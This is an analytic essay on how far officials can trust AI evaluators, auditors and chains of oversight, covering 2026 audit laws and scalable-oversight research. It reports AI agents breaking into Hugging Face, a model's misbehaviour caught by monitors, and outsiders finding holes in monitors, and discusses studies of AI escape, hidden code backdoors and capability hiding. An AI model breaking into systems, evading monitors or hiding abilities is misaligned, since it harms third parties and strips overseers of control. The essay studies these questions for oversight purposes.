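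Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that this is false once the company's internal models are counted. If so, the evaluators changed their minds because of evidence that an outsider could not have had. That supports embedding evaluators, though for the access to data it gives them rather than for long conversation with engineers.

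Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version of the study, and METR acknowledged that it left out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of these bottlenecks, which affect whether the acceleration will continue.

The result also changed as others reported it. Newsroom America describes the study as a claim that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. In Mowshowitz's summary, the total pace had doubled, and AI accounted for most of the increase. If AI accounted for 60 percent of the increase, for example, it sped up progress by a factor of 1.6.

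### Are evaluators enough?

Supporters can point out that an evaluator does not have to know everything the developer knows, only to check particular claims, which an official can require the developer to state. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around such claims, with outsiders trying to verify or falsify what a company says about its safety. Evaluators do this well when one good counterexample is enough, as when they found holes in the companies' monitors. METR also published an awkward result about GPT-5.6 Sol and reported all its uncertainty. An evaluator who tells readers how little he could establish gives them some reason to believe him when he is confident.

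Sceptics can use much of the same material. The best-known evaluator could not tell whether a model's time horizon was 11 hours or 270. Models are improving quickly, while new tasks and human baselines take time to prepare. The main worry in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* is that the arrangements are voluntary, which gives the companies considerable control over what outsiders investigate. Evaluators cannot stop a release even if they find a serious fault.

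How much the official should trust independent evaluators depends on what they claim. When they report that a safeguard failed, he has good reason to believe them because they can show how they broke it. When they report that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm, he is relying on incomplete tests and the company's records. He should treat that conclusion as an informed opinion, better than the company's own assurance but well short of a certificate.

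### Scoring evaluators against events

Nobody yet knows how good independent evaluators' opinions are, but some are on record. METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR had previously found that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models spreading copies of themselves.

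On 26 June 2026 METR called the detection of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. This counts somewhat against METR's confidence in the company's monitoring. But METR's statement was too vague to score, because it was about tendencies such as systematic power-seeking, and it is debatable whether the break-in was an example.

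Before each release, evaluators could estimate the probability of a defined incident within six months. A third party would later grade each estimate with the Brier score, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator gives every model a 5 percent chance, and one model in ten has an incident. Her average score is 0.0925. Someone who knew nothing about the models but always said 10 percent would score 0.09, slightly better. In this example, an evaluator has to score below 0.09 to show she can tell dangerous models from safe ones.

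Major releases are too rare to test evaluators' predictions quickly, so evaluators should also predict smaller events, such as whether outside researchers will bypass a safeguard within 90 days. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an event. For example, IT Pro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a number the company is unlikely to accept.

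Testing evaluators on planted faults would give an answer sooner. A company could train twenty versions of a model, ten of them with a fault deliberately hidden by its engineers, and give all twenty to an embedded team, to outsiders with only an API and to its own safety staff who did not know which versions were faulty. If the embedded team found eight of the ten and the outsiders found three, with few false alarms from either, the official would know roughly how much access helps. Deliberate faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the scores would probably overstate how well each group finds accidental ones.

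## Who vouches for the evaluators

Until a company runs such a test, an official who receives an evaluator's report needs another way to judge whether the evaluator is competent. He would ask a surgeon or an electrician for a credential. AI evaluators have no equivalent yet, but since July 2026 two American states have passed laws about auditing AI, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

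### How a credential works

A credential begins with a written standard, such as a wiring code. A certifier examines a person or inspects a thing against the standard and issues a certificate to whatever passes. An accreditor then checks the certifier, for example by watching its inspectors at work and reading their files. In the European Union, each member state has one national accreditation body, and these bodies check one another.

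Accreditors who inspect one another could still share a mistake. People trust the system mainly because governments give some certifiers legal authority, or because outsiders can see the results. Visible results are better evidence that certifiers judge well, since legal authority only settles who decides. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) reports that an insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment, when electricity was burning down buildings. If the tests had been worthless, certified equipment would have kept catching fire, and insurers would have paid for the damage.

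A certificate can cover a person, a procedure or a result. A surgeon's certificate shows that she met a standard of knowledge, and her hospital's accreditation shows that it follows certain routines, but neither shows that a particular patient's operation went well. In AI, a state could certify that an auditor is competent, an auditor could certify that a company followed its own safety plan, and someone could certify that a model is safe. The official wants to know whether the model is safe, but the new American laws deal only with auditors and procedures.

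### Do certified doctors do better?

Researchers have studied the link between credentials and performance most thoroughly in medicine. American doctors need a state licence to practise and can also earn board certification, which usually requires specialist training and an examination. Sharp and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies that compared the results of certified doctors with those of other doctors. Of 33 findings, 16 favoured certified doctors, 3 favoured the others and 14 showed no clear difference. Few of the studies used suitable methods.

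In a later and much larger study, Gray and colleagues (2024) linked the examination scores of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors to about 455,000 admissions of older patients. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since about 3.5 percent of patients died in that time, the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand admissions. The ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors during training did not predict patients' outcomes. This is surprising if long contact is the best way to judge someone, though supervisors may have been reluctant to give low ratings. Several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the examination.

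Such findings are hard to interpret because doctors who score well may get jobs in better hospitals or treat healthier patients, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. Even if the adjustments are perfect, the examination may identify good doctors without improving them.

A rule change helped researchers deal with selection when studying whether requiring doctors to renew their certification improves care. The American Board of Internal Medicine gave lifelong certificates to doctors who certified before 1990 but required later ones to renew every ten years. Gray and colleagues (2014) compared doctors certified in 1989 with doctors certified in 1991, who differed little except in which rule applied to them. Once the 1991 group had to renew, hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent increased similarly for both groups' patients, but the cost of treating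 the 1991 group's patients grew about 2.5 percent less.

How much selection matters depends on who is using the credential. A patient choosing a surgeon doesn't care whether the examination made her better, as long as surgeons who pass it tend to be better. A government that makes the certificate compulsory should care, because the requirement will exclude people and impose costs, and may bring no improvement.

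### Who pays the auditor

A qualified auditor may still give a false report if the company he audits can replace him. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The state regulator approved the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

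The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They changed the terms of the audit for two years in 233 of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not due to competence. Plants under the new terms also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21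 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from random assignment and how much from central payment or repeat measurements. The repeat measurements were possible because a technician can go back and sample the same chimney. Evaluators can similarly repeat an attack on an AI company's monitoring system, but they have no comparable way to re-measure whether a model is safe.

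Credit-rating agencies show what can happen without such safeguards. These firms grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s bond sellers have paid for the grades. A bank with a new mortgage security could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. According to the American government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 percent of those given that grade in 2006. American regulators had given the agencies an official credential by recognising them and writing their grades into financial rules.

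Payment was probably not the only cause, since the agencies also assumed in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found good evidence that payment matters. Moody's began charging the sellers of bonds in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. During those years S&P graded the same bonds lower than Moody's did, and after it switched to charging sellers, its grades rose to match.

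### The AI audit laws of 2026

Illinois acted first with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026).

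At the end of that month, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act's rules. It may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

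| Arrangement | Who qualifies as an auditor | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Organisations that the state designates, under criteria due by January 2028 | Any company that wants an assessment, at market rates | The risks of an AI system |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who registers and meets rules on independence, from January 2029 | The parties decide, so usually the audited company | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law |
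| Illinois SB 315 | A firm with "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety | The developer | Whether the developer followed its own safety plan and met its duties to report |
| White House accord | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Each company | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended |
| EU AI Act | Commission staff, or experts with AI expertise and no ties to developers | The Commission | Whether a model complies with the Act, and whether it poses risks across the EU |

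Illinois requires companies to hire auditors but has no body to vet them. California will have vetted auditors, but SB 813 doesn't require any company to use them. An accounting firm can meet the Illinois law's test of competence if it has employed the right people or hired them as consultants. In their Korea Times article, two founders of a company that sells AI assurance argue that accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls and will hire people who understand the most advanced models, but will find it hard to build that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards. Evaluation organisations have the expertise but don't do this kind of audit, and the founders think many would be ineligible because they do research with the developers. The law's wording is narrower than that. It bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has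 a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't settle whether free use of a model or of computing power would count.

The Illinois auditor also works to a standard that the developer largely wrote. The law lists ten subjects for a safety plan to cover, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer decides what to promise on each, and the auditor checks whether it kept its promises, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

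In Illinois, a developer must let auditors see all the material they reasonably need, but it may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It can also redact the finished report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. State officials may therefore know that an auditor found a deviation but not what it was.

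All three state laws try to protect the auditor's independence. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors may not examine their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or audit work they were largely responsible for at the company in the previous twelve months. These rules deal with bribes and conflicts of interest, but not with the problem in Gujarat, where a plant could hire a different auditor the next year. None of the American arrangements has random assignment, central payment or routine re-inspection. Only the European Commission chooses its own experts, and it uses them only when it decides to investigate.

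### Changes since October

The accord has become somewhat more definite since the companies signed it. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it committed them to independent assessments and to a board committee that would receive the auditors' reports, but it set no dates. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it appointed no common auditor and specified no single testing method. On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed for the board committee to meet by then.

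IT Pro reported that OpenAI had already cited the accord when it announced its four assessors in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and set very different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the point about the terms is sound, and the accord does not rule out such terms.

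Other governments may go further. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license audit organisations, and that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

### Should governments credential auditors now?

The strongest argument for acting now is that companies are about to hire auditors whether or not anyone has vetted them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, argues that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for audit firms that would probably do well under a licensing scheme, but their worry is reasonable. A company that can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, or doesn't want a thorough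 one, has every reason to buy the cheapest.

Registration would also create records that nobody has today. Illinois reports must list everyone who worked on the audit and include the lead auditor's signature. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe what they could not examine and to keep their evidence for ten years. If a model later causes harm, investigators can find out who approved the company's controls and on what basis. Over time, the public could learn which auditors to trust.

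Supporters also argue from precedent. Citizen Portal reports that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, told a hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The comparison is weaker support than it seems. When American law began requiring listed companies to have audits in the 1930s, accountants had long been keeping and checking books, so regulators had some idea of what a competent accountant knew.

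Opponents object that nobody yet knows which qualifications predict good judgment of AI. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued similarly in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the field had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, though companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature and warned that a registry without clear standards would breed distrust. Both organisations represent companies that would have to pay for audits, and the industry is partly responsible for the lack of standards. But they are right that a certificate based on the wrong qualification could do harm, by shutting out capable people who lack it, as formal credentials would have shut out the Cumbrian sheep farmers, and by falsely reassuring officials who have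 no other way to check.

California has already accepted one qualification without such evidence. Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the profession's rules automatically meets the registry's standards on independence and competent staff. Those rules include a duty to be competent, but they grew out of auditing accounts. The state is in effect assuming that accountants will know when a question about an AI model is outside their expertise.

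The objection is much stronger against an examination or an exclusive licence than against a registry. A registry that shows who did each audit, for whom and with what access can be set up without knowing what makes a good auditor, and it would help people find out. Governments could require one now and wait for evidence before deciding whom to bar from auditing. But they should not wait to address how auditors are paid, because the Gujarat auditors reported falsely even though the state had approved them.

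### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could test qualifications directly by collecting audit files from AI companies, some with known faults and similar ones without. The faulty files could include records from the weeks before an incident that outsiders later confirmed. The researchers would give the files to accountants, security auditors, researchers who evaluate models, engineers who have trained models, and a comparison group with no relevant qualification. If one group found 60 percent of the faults and another found 40 percent, a study with about a hundred people in each group, each reading one file, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be needed if each read several files. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because an auditor who marked every file as faulty would find every fault.

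If accountants did as well as engineers, California's exemption would look sensible. If a written examination predicted success better than job titles or years of experience, just as examination scores were better predictors than supervisors' ratings for hospital doctors, governments would have a basis for a licence. If nothing predicted success, they would do better to spend the money on re-inspection.

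Testing the effect of payment would take many more companies than the few that build the most advanced models. AB 1405 may provide them, because it covers any audit of an AI system's controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Once the registry opens, California could assign auditors at random to half of a group of willing companies, pay those auditors from a central fund, and send a second team to repeat some of the audit work in both halves. The legislature would have to provide the money, since the law limits registration fees to the cost of running the registry.

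## Passing judgment along a chain from laypeople to superhuman AI

A licence that predicted good audits would help the official choose an auditor, but it would help a citizen less, because citizens usually hear about an audit from a politician or a newspaper. The auditor may also depend on an AI system, because the records of a large model's behaviour can contain more text than any team could read. Several parties may stand between the citizen and the model, and each has to decide how much to believe the next.

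### Six parties and five links

Suppose a new model knows more than any person about some dangerous subject, and a country has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The official works for the regulator. The evaluator examines the new model with an AI assistant, an older and weaker model that he has tested for a long time.

| Who judges | Whom or what they judge | What they have to know about it | Expertise they use |
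|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Legislature or court | Whether it has kept its word, and who influences it | Ubiquitous and local discrimination |
| Legislature or court | Regulator | Whether it has the staff, powers and independence to do the job | Outward signs, and referred expertise from overseeing other regulators |
| Regulator | Evaluator | What the tests can show, who pays for them, and how past verdicts turned out | Interactional expertise in testing |
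| Evaluator | AI assistant | How often it is right on questions of this kind, and what it tends to miss | Contributory expertise in testing |
| AI assistant | Stronger AI model | Whether the model's work is correct, and whether it conceals anything | A weaker version of the stronger model's abilities |

No party in the table needs to know everything the next one knows. Citizens and legislators judge institutions, so they can judge an AI regulator by the same kinds of evidence they use for a medicines regulator. The official needs some grasp of testing. Collins and Evans devised their categories for people, so the categories fit the last row badly.

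An evaluator can check an assistant by comparing its verdicts with those of specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI-written answers to questions in their fields, and had AI judges make the same choices. The dietitians agreed with the AI judges 68 percent of the time and the psychologists 64 percent, where chance would have produced 50 percent. Models newer than the 2024 ones tested may do much better. Specialists also disagree with each other, so agreement with them is not the same as accuracy. Even so, an evaluator who hasn't compared his own assistant with specialists doesn't know how far to trust its verdicts.

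### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each link passes on a yes-or-no verdict correctly with probability p and reverses it otherwise. If the verdict is right with probability q when it reaches a link, it leaves the link right in two cases: the verdict was right and the link kept it, or it was wrong and the link reversed it. The new probability is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Applying this rule n times, starting from the truth, gives:

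P(final verdict is right) = ½(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ)

In the table, p is 0.9. The third column gives the factor by which the final verdict multiplies a listener's odds. In the last column, three independent judges vote at each link.

| Links | Final verdict right | Factor for the odds | Right with three independent judges per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 97.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 3.1 | 92.1% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 2.0 | 87.5% |
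| 10 | 55.4% | 1.2 | 78.1% |

If each of the five people in a chain is right 90 percent of the time, the citizen at the end therefore gets a correct verdict about two times in three. For her verdict to be right 90 percent of the time, each of the five would have to be right almost 98 percent of the time.

Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If all three always make the same ones, the figure for five links stays at 66.4 percent. If they give one shared answer half the time and judge independently otherwise, it rises to about 75 percent.

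The formula also assumes that every link is equally reliable, that errors at different links are independent, and that each person sees only the verdict they receive. The last assumption is often too pessimistic. If the evaluator publishes his report, a citizen who can understand it can bypass the legislature and the regulator, which shortens the chain from five links to three.

The assumption that links err equally often in both directions is too optimistic, because people have more reason to soften bad news than good. Suppose instead that each link always passes on "safe" correctly but turns "unsafe" into "safe" one time in ten. Later mistakes then never cancel earlier ones, so a warning gets through all five links only 59 percent of the time, and the citizen hears that the other 41 percent of dangerous models are safe.

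### The case that chains can extend

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a chain of judges can reach a system far beyond human ability if each judge has help and is only slightly weaker than what it judges. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), which he wrote with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, describes a method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question that is too hard for her into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI model, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to answer directly as this team would have. The person works with copies of the new model on harder questions, and the process repeats.

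An evaluator might use a team of this kind to find out whether a model has worked against its developers, without having to read the full logs herself. She could ask one copy to list every file the model changed on a given day, another to say which changes were unrelated to the model's task, and a third to check the model's explanations.

The method depends on whether hard judgments break down into parts that weaker judges can handle. The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person, so they don't show that human questions break down so neatly. A sign of trouble may also be spread so thinly over a year's logs that no single part contains it. The best reason for hope is that some judgments that look instinctive do have parts. Collins found eight reasons why physicists ignored Clapham's paper, though he needed decades among physicists to find them.

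Other researchers have proposed variations. In debate, which Christiano helped to develop, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, who only has to notice which side's argument fails. Debate would let the official hear an opposing argument as well as the company's. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them judge which behaviour a stronger model should learn.

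Some experiments suggest that a teacher can also bring out abilities it lacks itself, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, including some wrong answers. Averaged over 15 language tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, passing the smaller models' 79.2 percent. The larger models seem to have combined what they already knew with what the smaller ones knew, since they gained most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. But these tasks did not reward a model for hiding what it could do, which is the case that worries evaluators most.

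### Measuring the gap between judge and judged

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, which turns a difference in points into a chance of winning:

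P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard wins half its games against a Houdini with the same rating, and one in eleven against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and Houdini, because a model may be better at hiding things than at finding them. The researchers compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better. In most of the games, performance in at least one of the two roles improved steadily with general ability. The researchers fitted lines to these ratings and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 general points stronger than the first Guard, if overseers used the best number of steps.

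| Game | Guard's task | As models became more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group conversation | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini hid in a program | Houdinis improved faster | 10.0% |
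| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guards improved, Houdinis barely changed | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the estimate is hardly better than guessing. More encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more skilled judges did better, while more skilled debaters did not become harder to judge. On one of the other sets, neither role improved much.

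Engels and colleagues estimate a chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step. This gives a lower estimate than the formula for passing on a verdict. It suits a hostile model because a later mistake is unlikely to undo the damage once such a model gets past its overseer.

Their calculation shows when an extra link is worth having. Suppose the target is 400 points stronger than the first Guard and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. If hiding and finding are equally hard, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24 percent of the time, but both succeed only 6 percent of the time, so the extra link makes success less likely. If the game instead gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis, a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. Two steps each succeed 76 percent of the time,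 and both succeed 58 percent of the time, but with four steps the chance that all succeed falls to 52 percent. Amplification therefore needs tasks in which finding a fault is much easier than hiding one, and even then adding too many links lowers the chance of success.

These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated what a chain would do, so they did not observe one mistake leading to another. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, and the planted faults in the code were often obvious to people. The figures also come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. They are more useful as an example of how to measure a chain than as an estimate of how far a chain of today's models would reach.

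Overseers also have to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight has a 1 percent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without one is about half. A company that repeated the process for every new model and major update might reach 69 rounds within a few years.

### The case that chains run out

A person has to rely on the first AI model in a chain, however long the chain is. She can use downward discrimination to judge a model that knows less than she does, but sooner or later she depends on one that knows more. She can then look at its record on questions she could check, but has to hope it does as well on the others.

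A weaker model may be no better at judging a stronger one. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a striking result from an unreleased OpenAI model. It called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Nobody has settled whether GPT-5.6 Sol was right. It might well have given the same answer about a sound proof that it couldn't follow, so an evaluator who got this reply would still need a mathematician.

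AI judges may also share the blind spots of the models they judge. Goel and colleagues gave 39 models several thousand hard questions to answer in their own words, and asked nine models, some of them among the 39, to mark the answers without a key. The researchers had measured each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 41 percent on the multiple-choice versions, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, compared with 51 percent. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

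Goel and colleagues had to separate shared mistakes from agreement that comes from being right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, and err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they match on 91 percent, their agreement is halfway between that chance level and 100 percent, so they score 0.5 on a simple measure of similarity. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

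Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If this continues, an evaluator will gain less and less from adding a second company's model to a panel, much as a novice gains little from followers who copy one expert. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation and did not show what causes it. They also used multiple-choice tests, so models may differ more when they write long arguments.

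Small gaps are the remaining worry. Supporters of amplification reply that judges can have help, and that with enough help each step might be right 99.9 percent of the time, so a chain of ten steps would be right about 99 percent of the time. But nobody has shown that judges can reach such accuracy on the questions that matter for safety.

### Checks that shorten the chain

Sometimes a person can check a claim without trusting anyone between her and the source. When an evaluator defeats a safeguard, the official can watch him do it. Mathematics has a more powerful check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every definition and step is precise enough for a computer to confirm that the conclusion follows, whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's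 word for the mathematics.

The alternative takes a lot of expert time. In May 2026, OpenAI sent a proof about distances between points in the plane to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. For OpenAI's next set of results, in August, anyone who wants to know what the Lean code proves can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. An expert would need to read only a small part of the work, and a program would check the rest.

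AI has also greatly reduced the human labor such checks require. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate the 166-page paper. His figure rests on a guess that a page of research takes twenty times as long to translate as a page of a textbook, but even if it is ten times too high, people would have needed more than 13,000 hours.

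The difference between checked and unchecked proofs became important on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test of the model on about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

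A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would reject a proof with this kind of error. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about those without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot work out the model's success rate, which they need to judge it by its track record.

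Readers still need mathematicians to judge the unchecked results, and there are too few of them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI took the opposite course with a proof, announced on 26 October, about the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. The committee may be excellent, but the public has to rely on its word until it publishes the proof.

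### What a person must still judge

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true. Scientific American wrote that such a certificate "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that it does not verify the written paper. They gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the proof, but a reader who took this as a check of the written argument would have been misled.

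The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. The paper bounds one quantity by assuming control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in the Lean code. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong, and accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

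Bastounis and colleagues used an AI assistant in a way that other judges could copy. They told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch and asked it to look for one. Its agreement is weak evidence, because they had asked a leading question. But it also gave the page of the paper and the lines of code, so a mathematician could check the mismatch herself.

They also prove that no procedure can faithfully translate every mathematical text into formal language, because resolving ambiguities is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it does not prevent a mathematician from reading a single statement and deciding whether it says what she meant.

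Somebody has to make that decision, because Lean will accept a true statement that is useless. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true, since there are no such numbers. A small error in a definition can make an impressive theorem equally empty. The Navier–Stokes result shows that the choice of statement matters even when there is no error. OpenAI says that it proved statements C and D of the official problem, and that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, and statements C and D allow an outside force. A layperson who hears that the equations "blow up" might not guess that a force is involved. Explaining this to her requires knowledge of the subject, but far less time than checking 166 pages.

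An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release recommends formal proofs wherever possible but says that people still have to understand the results and take responsibility for them, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

The official could use this kind of check on parts of his question. Cook notes that people can formally verify that a set of security policies is consistent, and a company might prove that its rules never allow a model's agents to send data to an outside address. The proof would cover only the rules as written, so the agents might still exploit a bug in another program. Nobody has a formal statement of "this model is safe", and if a company offered one, the official would still have to judge whether it matched what he means by "safe". For that he would need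 someone fluent in both the formal language and the ways models fail.

### How to find out how far chains reach

Researchers could test the formula by having a strong model make several hundred claims, half of them false, and argue for each as well as it could. A weaker model would judge each claim and report to an evaluator, who would report to an official, who would report to a layperson. The researchers would record the verdict at every link, measure each link's accuracy, and check whether the final verdict was as reliable as the formula predicts. If it was less reliable, that would suggest that errors compound, for example because a confident early mistake persuades everyone after it.

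They could also compare three assistants from one company with three from different companies. If the final verdict would be right 87.5 percent of the time with independent errors and 75 percent of the time with partly shared errors, testing about 155 claims with each arrangement would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

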